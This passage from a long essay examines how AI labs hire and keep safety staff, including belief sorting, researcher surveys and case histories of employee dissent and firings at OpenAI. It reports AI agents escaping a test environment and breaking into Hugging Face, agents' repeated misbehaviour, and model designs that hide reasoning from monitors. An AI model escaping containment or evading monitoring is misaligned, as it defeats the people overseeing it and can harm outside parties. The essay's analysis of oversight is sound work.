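A lab with a fixed number of posts would take fewer people from each group, but the shares would be the same. The largest increase comes from the nominators, who reach people who would not have applied, but it depends on the boldest assumption. Some objectors might accept an invitation from a body they trust, especially if it promised to support them in a dispute. Others think safety work at a lab is harmful, and a more polite invitation won't change their minds.

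The result also depends on how many objectors there are at the start. If only 100 of the 1,000 were objectors, they would make up about 6% of the team after all three changes.

### Whether protection from dismissal matters more

The main alternative to this view is that who hires an adviser matters less than who can reassign or dismiss them. US federal judges, for example, sometimes rule against the president who nominated them because their jobs are secure.

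In the invented team, protection would need only a small effect to match the gain from equal offer rates. Assume, as before, that each objector has a 50% chance of noticing a certain flaw and raising it, and everyone else has a 10% chance. In the original team of 35, an average of 4.7 people would raise it. If equal offer rates increased objectors' share of those 35 posts to 16%, the average would be 5.7. Protection could produce the same average without any additional objectors being hired if it raised everyone else's chance from 10% to about 13%.

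Dissenters can also be protected without being given a job for life. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui modelled how rules for internal argument affect people's decisions about whether to speak. They found that rules which require logical reasons and give both sides a fair hearing can encourage useful dissent while limiting its opportunistic use. A lab could adopt such rules immediately, without waiting for a panel to choose recruits.

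However, protection cannot make people raise a doubt they don't have, so it would help only with flaws that somebody had already noticed.

Managers have a stronger reason to avoid hiring a difficult safety adviser if they know the adviser will be hard to remove. As long as managers do the hiring, job protection could therefore lead them to screen candidates more for their beliefs and hire fewer objectors. Outside hiring and protection from dismissal would work better together than either would alone.

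By this arithmetic, protection is not always the more effective reform either. If nominators brought in enough objectors to make up 36% of the 35 staff, about 8.5 people would raise the flaw on average. To match that, protection would have to more than double the other staff's chance of raising it, from 10% to 22%. Which reform does more therefore depends mostly on whether nominators can persuade objectors to join and on how many colleagues currently keep quiet out of fear, and nobody has measured either at a lab.

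Keeping objectors at the same rate as other staff would take more than a ban on dismissals, since objectors also leave because they keep losing arguments. Managers sometimes have good reasons to dismiss people, as OpenAI said it had when it fired the three researchers in 2026. A ban on firing safety staff would protect even someone who had leaked secrets, but if the ban made an exception for leaks, the company would decide who had leaked. An outside body could hear such disputes before a dismissal took effect. It would need to judge evidence of misconduct, which is probably easier for outsiders than judging who will be a good tester.

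### Judging skill and getting information

That difficulty is the most practical objection to a hiring panel. The managers MATS interviewed put the most trust in evidence from having worked with a candidate, which panel members would seldom have. The panel may favour people with famous papers over someone who quietly finds faults that others miss. It could set candidates a practical test, such as finding a planted flaw in a model, and mark the answers without seeing names. It could also recruit former lab researchers, although they would come from the same small community and might trust the same referees. If outsiders only draw up a shortlist, their mistakes matter less, because the company's own experts can still pick the most skilled person on it.

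Even a skilled appointee may struggle to learn what is going on. Much of what matters before a launch is discussed informally, and managers may be slow to invite someone they did not choose. Van den Steen found that people with shared beliefs communicate more, so people at a lab might speak somewhat less frankly without anyone deciding to exclude the newcomer. Some secrecy would also be legitimate, because a leaked model or security plan could do serious damage.

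Formal rights of access would help an appointee get documents. Gomez and colleagues distinguish general policies and organisation charts from incident records, staff interviews and technical material such as code and test results. They favour combining an internal audit chief with outside specialists, partly because the company can then give different people different levels of access. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors governance records and interviews with staff as well as technical access. But no rule can make a colleague mention over lunch that a test result looked odd. An appointee who already has friends at the lab will hear more of these informal remarks, which is a reason to include some former employees on a shortlist even if they are less independent.

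### Who appoints the panel

Someone also has to choose the panel's members. If the lab's chief executive chooses them, the lab could end up with the same safety staff as before, hired through a procedure that looks more respectable. If AI safety nonprofits choose them, the decision would rest with the community whose uniformity was part of the problem. A government could appoint the panel instead, but a president who wanted faster AI development might fill it with people who don't raise objections.

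A lab could reduce the problem by dividing the appointments. A university body, a regulator and the lab's own safety staff might each name one member for a fixed term, and none could remove another's choice. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division of power for an auditor of auditors, in which a nonprofit would set the standards and a government would give them final approval. OpenAI could instead give the job to its Safety and Security Committee, but the committee's members come from the nonprofit board, and most of that board also directs the company.

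The people who appoint the panel need only be less dependent on the next launch than the managers they replace, even if they have other interests and opinions. A company can sometimes find such people among its own staff. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) counted executives as independent if they had joined before the current chief executive, and found that firms with fewer of them tended to be less profitable. At a lab still run by its founder, almost nobody would meet that test.

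## How strongly organisations sort people by belief

Outside hiring can change a safety team much only if current hiring filters out many objectors. The invented example assumed a strong filter, with the odds of finding an objector 16 times lower among the staff who remain than among qualified candidates. Nobody has measured this difference at a lab. Psychologists and economists have measured how strongly other organisations sort people by personality and politics, and their results suggest a much weaker filter, although party politics may be a poor guide to moral objections.

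### Personality

Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, tested the central claim of the attraction-selection-attrition model, that organisations fill up with similar people. They compared personality scores for about 13,000 managers at 142 US organisations and found that managers with the same employer resembled one another. The pattern held when they compared organisations within the same industry.

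The resemblance between colleagues may still be small, because a statistical test can detect a tiny one in a sample of 13,000. It could arise because companies hire similar people or because staff grow similar after they arrive. The scores also came from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which covers traits such as whether someone is outgoing or reserved, so a lab's staff could have similar scores and still disagree strongly about whether to build AI.

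People also resemble others who do the same job. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found that personalities were similar within both. So if a lab's safety staff were more cautious than its engineers, this might be because cautious people go into safety work everywhere. A fairer test of the lab's hiring would compare its safety staff with safety researchers elsewhere.

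The evidence on who stays is weaker. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked for evidence that the remaining staff become more alike as others leave, and found none.

### Party membership in Brazil

Party membership is closer to a belief than personality is. *Politics at Work* (Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso, 2022) linked Brazil's official party membership records to the owners and formal employees of private-sector businesses from 2002 to 2019. Depending on the year, a worker who belonged to a party was 48–72% more likely to work for an owner from the same party than for an owner from a different one. Sorting by race or gender was weaker. Owners were more likely to hire people from their own party, and those recruits were less likely to leave.

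Some of this sorting may not involve political preference. Members of a party often know each other, and small firms tend to recruit through acquaintances. The matching was indeed stronger in small firms, and also in senior jobs. But two tests suggest that owners' preferences matter too. In one, when an owner switched parties, the firm suddenly became more likely to hire members of the new party and less likely to hire members of the old one, though the owner presumably kept most of the same friends.

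The other test was an experiment in which 150 owners rated made-up CVs, knowing that they would receive real candidates who matched their ratings. The economists randomly added hints of party loyalty, such as volunteering for a campaign, to some CVs. Owners rated candidates from their own party higher than those from an opposing one. In a separate survey, 29% of owners said they considered applicants' political views.

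Managers from the owner's party earned 3.8% more than colleagues with no party. This suggests that employers' choices mattered more than workers' in the sorting, because people who badly wanted to work for an owner from their own party would have accepted lower wages to do it. Researchers could use pay in the same way to study a lab. If objectors turned down salaries that equally skilled people accepted, self-selection would account for much of the filtering.

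Only 7.8% of the workers belonged to a party, so the study cannot show how owners treat people with milder opinions. Colonnelli and colleagues also found that firms with more of the owner's fellow party members grew more slowly than similar firms. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Can Social Networks Explain Our Politics?*, Colonnelli advised taking this result "with a larger grain of salt" than usual because the firms may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

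### Party and departures among US executives

In *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (2022), Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura matched the top executives of about 1,500 listed US companies to voter records for 2008–2022. Executives who shared a party were 22% more likely to work at the same firm. Executives who did not share the party of most of their team were 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave, compared with an average turnover of 10.9%. This effect was more than four times as large after 2016 as before.

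Executives whose politics differ from their colleagues' may leave partly because they disagree about the business. Around the 2016 and 2020 elections, Democratic and Republican executives at the same firm differed in how readily they sold its shares, which suggests that they disagreed about its prospects. Where executives disagreed more, those who didn't share their colleagues' politics were especially likely to leave. Safety staff at an AI lab could similarly leave because they disagree with its leaders about whether a plan is sound.

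The records do not show whether an executive resigned in frustration or the company forced them out. Fos and colleagues found that teams' political makeup changed mainly because people joined or left, and much less because executives switched party. But people can change many of their views without updating their voter registration, so the study probably misses some of these changes.

### Applying the political figures to a lab

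These effects are much smaller than the one in the invented example. Suppose a lab sorted people as strongly as Brazilian businesses did in the most extreme year, so that a qualified non-objector was 1.72 times as likely as a qualified objector to end up on its safety team. The ratio of objectors to non-objectors would fall from 1.5 to 0.87. Objectors' share would drop from 60% to 47%, whereas in the invented example it dropped to 9%.

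The figures for departures are also milder than those in the example, where 50% of objectors and 80% of everyone else stayed. At the average yearly departure rates for US executives, about 48% of the political misfits would still be in their posts after five years, compared with about 56% of the others.

There are good reasons to expect more sorting at a lab. A shop assistant can work for an owner from a rival party without feeling complicit, but someone who objects to a lab may believe that it endangers everyone. The Brazilian sorting was also strongest where networks and seniority mattered, and labs hire through referees and their most important safety posts are senior. But some objectors want these jobs because they fear the lab's models, and a lab short of skilled testers has a reason to overlook their opinions. The political studies make it unwise to assume a factor of 16 without evidence,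 but they cannot rule it out.

### Surveys of AI researchers

There is very little direct evidence on this, though more would settle much of the question. Nobody appears to have published a sound survey since the start of 2025 comparing the views of the labs' safety staff with those of safety researchers elsewhere, either on the size of the risk or on whether frontier development is justified.

In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. People who lead work on AI safety evidently disagree widely about the danger. But the organisers had chosen whom to invite, and they broke down some answers by when respondents expected human-level AI, not by where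 they worked.

In interviews that Field and colleagues conducted in 2025, researchers at AI labs mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that could automate AI research. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. The four people who had left labs had mixed views. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the lab interviewees were research scientists in general, not specifically safety staff.

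The interviews would be a poor measure of the filter in any case, because many objectors also expect AI to become extremely powerful. Labs could therefore recruit almost entirely from people with that belief without filtering out any objectors.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts a more relevant question: when, if ever, should people build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists? Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry gave more varied answers. The groups also differed on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

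However, only about 10% of those contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship. Their reported averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Field did not separate lab employees from other safety researchers, and the industry group included engineers at companies of every kind. The gap shows that people who choose safety work worry more than other AI experts, as one would expect.

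An older survey, from May 2021, did record employers. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The average was about 21% among respondents at OpenAI, 28% among everyone who named an employer other than the institute (including the OpenAI group), and 80% among the institute's five respondents.

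OpenAI's staff thus looked either fairly typical or strikingly relaxed, depending on the comparison group. This result is now mainly of historical interest. The survey predates ChatGPT, no respondent listed DeepMind as their employer, and the groups were so small that one or two more replies could have changed the averages. The survey also didn't ask whether the labs should be doing this work.

The July 2026 letter on slowing AI cannot replace a survey, because it did not count the employees who disagreed.

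### Three reasons for a gap

If a good survey found that lab safety staff approve of frontier development much more often than safety researchers elsewhere, the gap could have arisen without labs filtering out objectors, though critics would probably blame filtering. People interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested several explanations for the divide between labs and universities, and these would also apply to safety staff.

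One explanation was that different people join the labs, with lab researchers saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for them. Another explanation was that insiders know more. A former lab researcher attributed much of the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", recalling that past arguments for why progress would stall had turned out to be wrong. If insiders have also seen safeguards work, they might reasonably be more confident than outsiders who have only read about them.

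After joining an organisation, people may also change their views for reasons other than evidence. Lab staff told the interviewers that their leaders encouraged discussion of AI that improves itself, while one PhD student thought an academic who raised it risked looking like a crackpot. Either environment could shift someone's opinion. At a lab, shares and friendships could also make it uncomfortable to conclude that the company should stop.

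A single survey of current staff cannot distinguish these causes, because all three produce the same gap. An earlier measurement can help, as an unrelated study of a public event at Harvard shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience about the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment before the event began. The median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% for a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. If the organisers had asked only afterwards, a reader might have attributed the audience's existing concern to the speakers.

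To study labs the same way, researchers would record people's views before they join and compare them with the views of similar people who went elsewhere. They would also need to keep following people who later leave, since resignations alone can change a team's average view. The table shows what researchers would find if each cause acted alone.

| Comparison | Different people join | Insiders know more | People change for other reasons |
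|---|---|---|---|
| Future lab staff and similar people going elsewhere, asked before they start | Gap already present | No gap | No gap |
| The same lab staff, asked a year later | Little change | More approval | More approval |
| Outsiders before and after seeing the lab's internal evidence | Little change | More approval | Little change |

All three causes probably operate, and these comparisons could show roughly how much each contributes. Suppose 80% of lab safety staff approve of frontier development, compared with 50% of safety researchers elsewhere. If 70% of the lab group already approved when they accepted their jobs, and outsiders' views haven't changed since, then 20 points of the 30-point gap existed before the lab group started work. If approval among outsiders rises from 50% to 56% after they see the internal evidence, that evidence might explain about six of the remaining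 ten points. That estimate could be too high, because outsiders who spend months at a lab may make friends there too.

Data on people who declined offers would help to explain the first 20 points. The lab wanted to hire these people, so its selection cannot account for their absence. If they objected far more often than those who accepted, self-selection explains some of the 20 points. The rest would come from belief screening or from objectors who never applied.

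Researchers would need to ask people about their beliefs before any hiring began, because someone who turned down a lab three years ago may since have hardened their views to justify the decision. They would also need to ask for reasons, since people decline jobs because of rent in San Francisco or a partner's career. Applicants would have little reason to admit an objection if they thought the lab might see their answers, so a university or a fellowship could collect the answers in confidence. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed people from Google DeepMind as well as university researchers, so it is feasible to survey lab staff and outsiders together.

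The results would affect which reform is worth trying. Outside nominators could narrow a gap in beliefs that exists before people join, but they could do little about one that comes from evidence people see after joining, since the objectors they recruited might reasonably change their minds too. If salaries, shares and friendships cause most of the gap, new objectors would gradually come to agree with their colleagues, and a lab might gain more from not paying its safety advisers in equity than from choosing different people.

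## What safety staff have done when they disagreed

No survey has established what safety staff at the labs privately think, but reporters have documented some of them acting on a disagreement. Staff have complained to managers, declined to sign a letter, signed other letters, criticised their employer online and resigned. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, so they may reflect that company's habits more than the industry's.

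### Arguments inside OpenAI

Complaining to a manager is probably the most common form of dissent, and outsiders seldom hear about it. One exception concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new rules for dangerous models, but testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a report carried by the Sun Journal. The employees expected the model to pass, but they objected because the company was treating a newly adopted safety procedure as an afterthought. The report does not identify them, so it is unclear whether complaining had consequences for them.

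In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cited the New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

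After the attack, OpenAI promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In late October, it said that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. So the two employees' warnings seem to have been correct, specific and early, but they changed nothing until the harm was done. OpenAI already had people who could see the problem and were willing to say so. Hiring more of them would have helped only if executives had found a larger number of warnings harder to dismiss.

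The executives' side of this exchange is missing, and it is uncertain whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped this attack. More may come out in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

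Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo urging the company to protect its models and research secrets from spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*. He also said that the company asked him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before his dismissal. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

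### The employees who did not sign for Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, reportedly because he had misled its members. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, and he soon returned. Transformer reported that Aschenbrenner, Leike, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appeared not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign.

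The dispute was over who should run the company, and no model release depended on it. Refusing to sign still took some courage, because 19 out of 20 colleagues had signed, which made a missing name conspicuous, and Altman was about to become everyone's boss again. The refusals did not affect the outcome, and all four had left the company by the middle of May 2024.

Transformer was writing about employees who had left OpenAI, so it would have missed anyone who refused to sign and stayed. Its reporting therefore does not show that OpenAI got rid of the people who refused. If the 95% figure is right, about one employee in 20 did not sign, and some of them may have been on holiday or uninterested. To find out whether refusing made people more likely to leave, researchers would have to track everyone who did not sign, including any who are still at OpenAI.

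The letter also shows that lab employees can act together and win. In the earlier example, 35 people all privately wanted a delay, but none of them knew who else would join in. OpenAI's staff could see in November 2023 that almost everyone was joining in, and they used that majority to defeat the board and restore the chief executive. A few testers with doubts about a launch don't have a majority behind them.

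### Two open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the labs to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other methods fail. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* recounts that some signatories also accused OpenAI of racing recklessly for dominance and retaliating against staff who raised concerns.

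All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, which suggests how risky they thought signing was. Kokotajlo, who signed under his own name, had already left and said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company. More than two years after the letter, the House Democrats were still asking Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

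*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, had 1,386 signatories, about a hundred times as many. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up, according to a later letter that KJZZ described. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of frontier lab employees, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If the labs employ 25,000 people, the share is about 5.5%. Not all the signatories were safety staff, so the letter cannot show how common this opinion is on safety teams.

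Signing was safer than it had been in 2024, at least at Anthropic, because Amodei signed too. In September both he and Altman endorsed pacing, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. But their clearest promises that month were to let outside evaluators see more, which doesn't by itself slow development. Constantin reported that OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, but its agents' repeated misbehaviour would explain that pause even if nobody had signed a letter.

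Some employees have made alarming statements on their own rather than in a group letter. Evan Hubinger did this when he publicly backed Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* treated his reply as adding to the alarm. The reply was brave in one sense, but it was not the kind of dissent that matters for a release decision, because Anthropic's leaders also say that AI could be catastrophic and Hubinger was not asking them to cancel anything.

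### Resignations in 2024 and 2026

Only some of the eight safety-minded people who left OpenAI in early 2024 explained why. Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time. His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's supply. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

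Leike lost the argument about resources. In the week he resigned, OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. By then, only three of the ten main contributors to a December 2023 post about the team's research grants still worked at the company.

The departures may also have led OpenAI to create its Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. OpenAI announced the committee eleven days after news of the team's closure. If the resignations prompted this, Leike achieved more by leaving than he had by arguing, but the company may already have been planning the committee. Fortune (2024) noted that Leike's criticisms could draw scrutiny to Altman's own seat on it, and Altman gave up the seat that September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*.

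Some employees have also left a lab to start a competing one. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among the safety-minded employees who left OpenAI around 2021, and they went on to found Anthropic. Their departure left OpenAI with fewer potential dissenters.

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached a far larger audience. According to Fortune (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He was especially worried about AI that can improve itself, and an outside report in late August on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. This made him more credible, because he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

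Four days after Coxon's post, Altman promised wider access for outside evaluators. The resignation probably helped prompt this, since the post had more than 115 million views by then. But the July letter and the report on the attack had already put pressure on both companies. Neither company is known to have cancelled a model because of Coxon.

Coxon's case is also weak evidence about how labs hire safety staff, because he worked on pretraining, helping to build the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). It would be useful to know whether he already had serious doubts when he started, since that would mean two labs hired him despite them. If he developed them later, what he saw inside made him less approving of frontier development, whereas some researchers who have worked at labs say that inside knowledge makes people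 more approving.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, and two researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. All three had belonged to the safety community before they joined. In 2025 Korbak, then at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with Wang as a co-author. Many recent models write out their reasoning on an internal scratchpad, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The paper argued that people can catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, and that developers should take care to preserve that ability.

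They kept arguing for this at OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

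Korbak's main disagreement was over how much access outsiders should have. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Glaese, the vice-president in charge of safety, wanted to be sure that outsiders would not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not see enough. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

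All three also criticised the industry in public under their own names. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. In a post that Mowshowitz collected, Korbak added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages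 automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

The researchers later described these conversations to the Wall Street Journal and in posts on X. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted the posts at length.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
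| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

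Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In the full statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns and has never dismissed anyone for doing so. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not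 link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting. A spokeswoman also told the Journal that using Signal was not the only reason and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and nobody has established who talked to The Information. Mowshowitz, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private.

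Some evidence suggests the firings were not retaliation. OpenAI had tolerated the public posts, and it gave Korbak a sensitive role despite his complaints about access. But it also fired three of its most prominent internal critics on the same afternoon and, they say, never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni himself seemed unsure, saying that part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

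How OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned could help settle this. The researchers' account would be more believable if one of those employees had used Signal in the same way, never criticised the company and kept their job, while OpenAI's would be more believable if it had treated everyone who broke the rule alike. The Safety and Security Committee could make that comparison in private without exposing any secrets.

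The researchers wrote to that committee and others, asking OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. But METR was one of four evaluators that OpenAI signed agreements with in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the three researchers consider the terms a retreat from what Altman had promised.

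Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This may well be true, but Korbak is in dispute with the company, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

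### Whether they opposed frontier development

Few of these people publicly asked their lab to stop building frontier AI. Leike urged OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company" and then joined Anthropic. The employees who complained about GPT-4o wanted it tested properly. Balesni wanted companies to avoid certain designs, and Korbak wanted METR to see more. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the government's help in slowing the race, but did not ask any one lab to drop out. Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, came closest to rejecting frontier AI development altogether.

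This is roughly what one would expect if labs attract mission-aligned people and few objectors, but also if objectors push only for changes they think they can get. Someone who thinks OpenAI should shut down knows that proposing it at a meeting would achieve nothing, whereas asking for another two weeks of tests might work. Their colleagues would hear only the request for more tests. The public demands therefore probably understate how many safety staff are objectors, by an unknown amount.

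The lack of open objectors did not prevent useful dissent. The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had found a specific fault, which an executive could understand without sharing their views on frontier development, whatever those were. This supports the argument that a safety team can do its job without people who oppose the company's business, but it also shows how little such a team can achieve once executives have set the schedule.

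### What famous cases leave out

Reporters are most likely to learn about a disagreement when someone loses an argument and leaves angry. A tester who persuades a manager to delay a launch by a week has no reason to tell anyone, and an employee who keeps quiet leaves nothing to report. Two very different labs could therefore look the same from outside. In this invented example, 500 employees at each lab disagree with some decision during a year:

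| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who disagree | 500 | 500 |
| Tell a manager | 100 | 10 |
| Get the decision changed | 60 | 0 |
| Resign in public | 4 | 4 |

At Lab A, dissent works for 60% of those who try it, though four employees in five say nothing. At Lab B, almost nobody speaks up, and nobody who does succeeds. A newspaper reader would know of four resignations at each lab and might conclude that dissent never works at either. OpenAI might resemble either lab. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra could have begun with a tester's objection that never became public.

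The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have had no equally famous cases, perhaps because their staff are content, are more afraid to speak out, or are approached by fewer reporters.

*Pacing the Frontier* could help with part of this problem, because people signed it before anyone knew what would happen to them. Researchers could compare the named signatories with colleagues in similar jobs at the same lab who did not sign. If many more of the signatories had left after two years, and especially if the lab had dismissed or reassigned them, that would be much better evidence than a handful of well-known departures. The comparison would still miss anyone too cautious to sign.

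### Hiring dissenters and keeping them

OpenAI hired Korbak and Balesni from outside organisations after they had publicly asked AI companies in a paper to keep their models' reasoning readable. Leaders at OpenAI had co-signed the paper, so the opinion was welcome at the time. Korbak and Balesni kept asking after they joined, as OpenAI had reason to expect, and turned out to be persistent dissenters. In their case hiring did not filter out dissent, but they left about a year later.

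How long dissenters stay matters as much as how many a lab hires. A lab that hires two a year will have about two at any time if each stays for one year, and about six if each stays for three. It could also have six by hiring six a year for one year each, but keeping people longer is probably better, because a person in their third year knows whom to ask about an odd result and is more likely to be present when executives discuss a launch. Resignation can win public attention, as Coxon's did, but it leaves the lab with one fewer person who might object to the next model.

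Labs often recruit safety staff through a network that includes nonprofits, government institutes and rival labs, and the staff keep their friends in that network after they join. An employee who is worried about a design naturally wants to ask an expert elsewhere whether the worry makes sense. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and the three researchers in 2026 lost their jobs in disputes over what they had told outside researchers. Whatever the truth of each case, safety staff risk being suspected of leaking because of the same contacts that keep them well informed.

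Someone nominated by outsiders would be in an even more awkward position, since colleagues might assume that they report back to the nominators. Before bringing in such a person, a lab would need the written rules that Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked for, covering whom safety staff may talk to, about what, and on which channels. It would also need someone other than the employee's managers to decide whether the employee had broken those rules.

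## Whether it matters who appoints the checker

Nobody has run a trial comparing AI safety staff appointed by outsiders with those appointed by a lab's managers. But other fields have sometimes changed who appoints their checkers in ways that let researchers measure the effect. The best evidence, from Indian factories and Italian town halls, suggests that checkers become more candid when the people they check can no longer rehire them. It is weaker evidence on whether outsiders would pick better people.

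### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, in western India, requires some of its heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times to measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the bill. For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the state's pollution regulator agreed to change these terms at about half of 473 plants for two years. The new terms had four parts:

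- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
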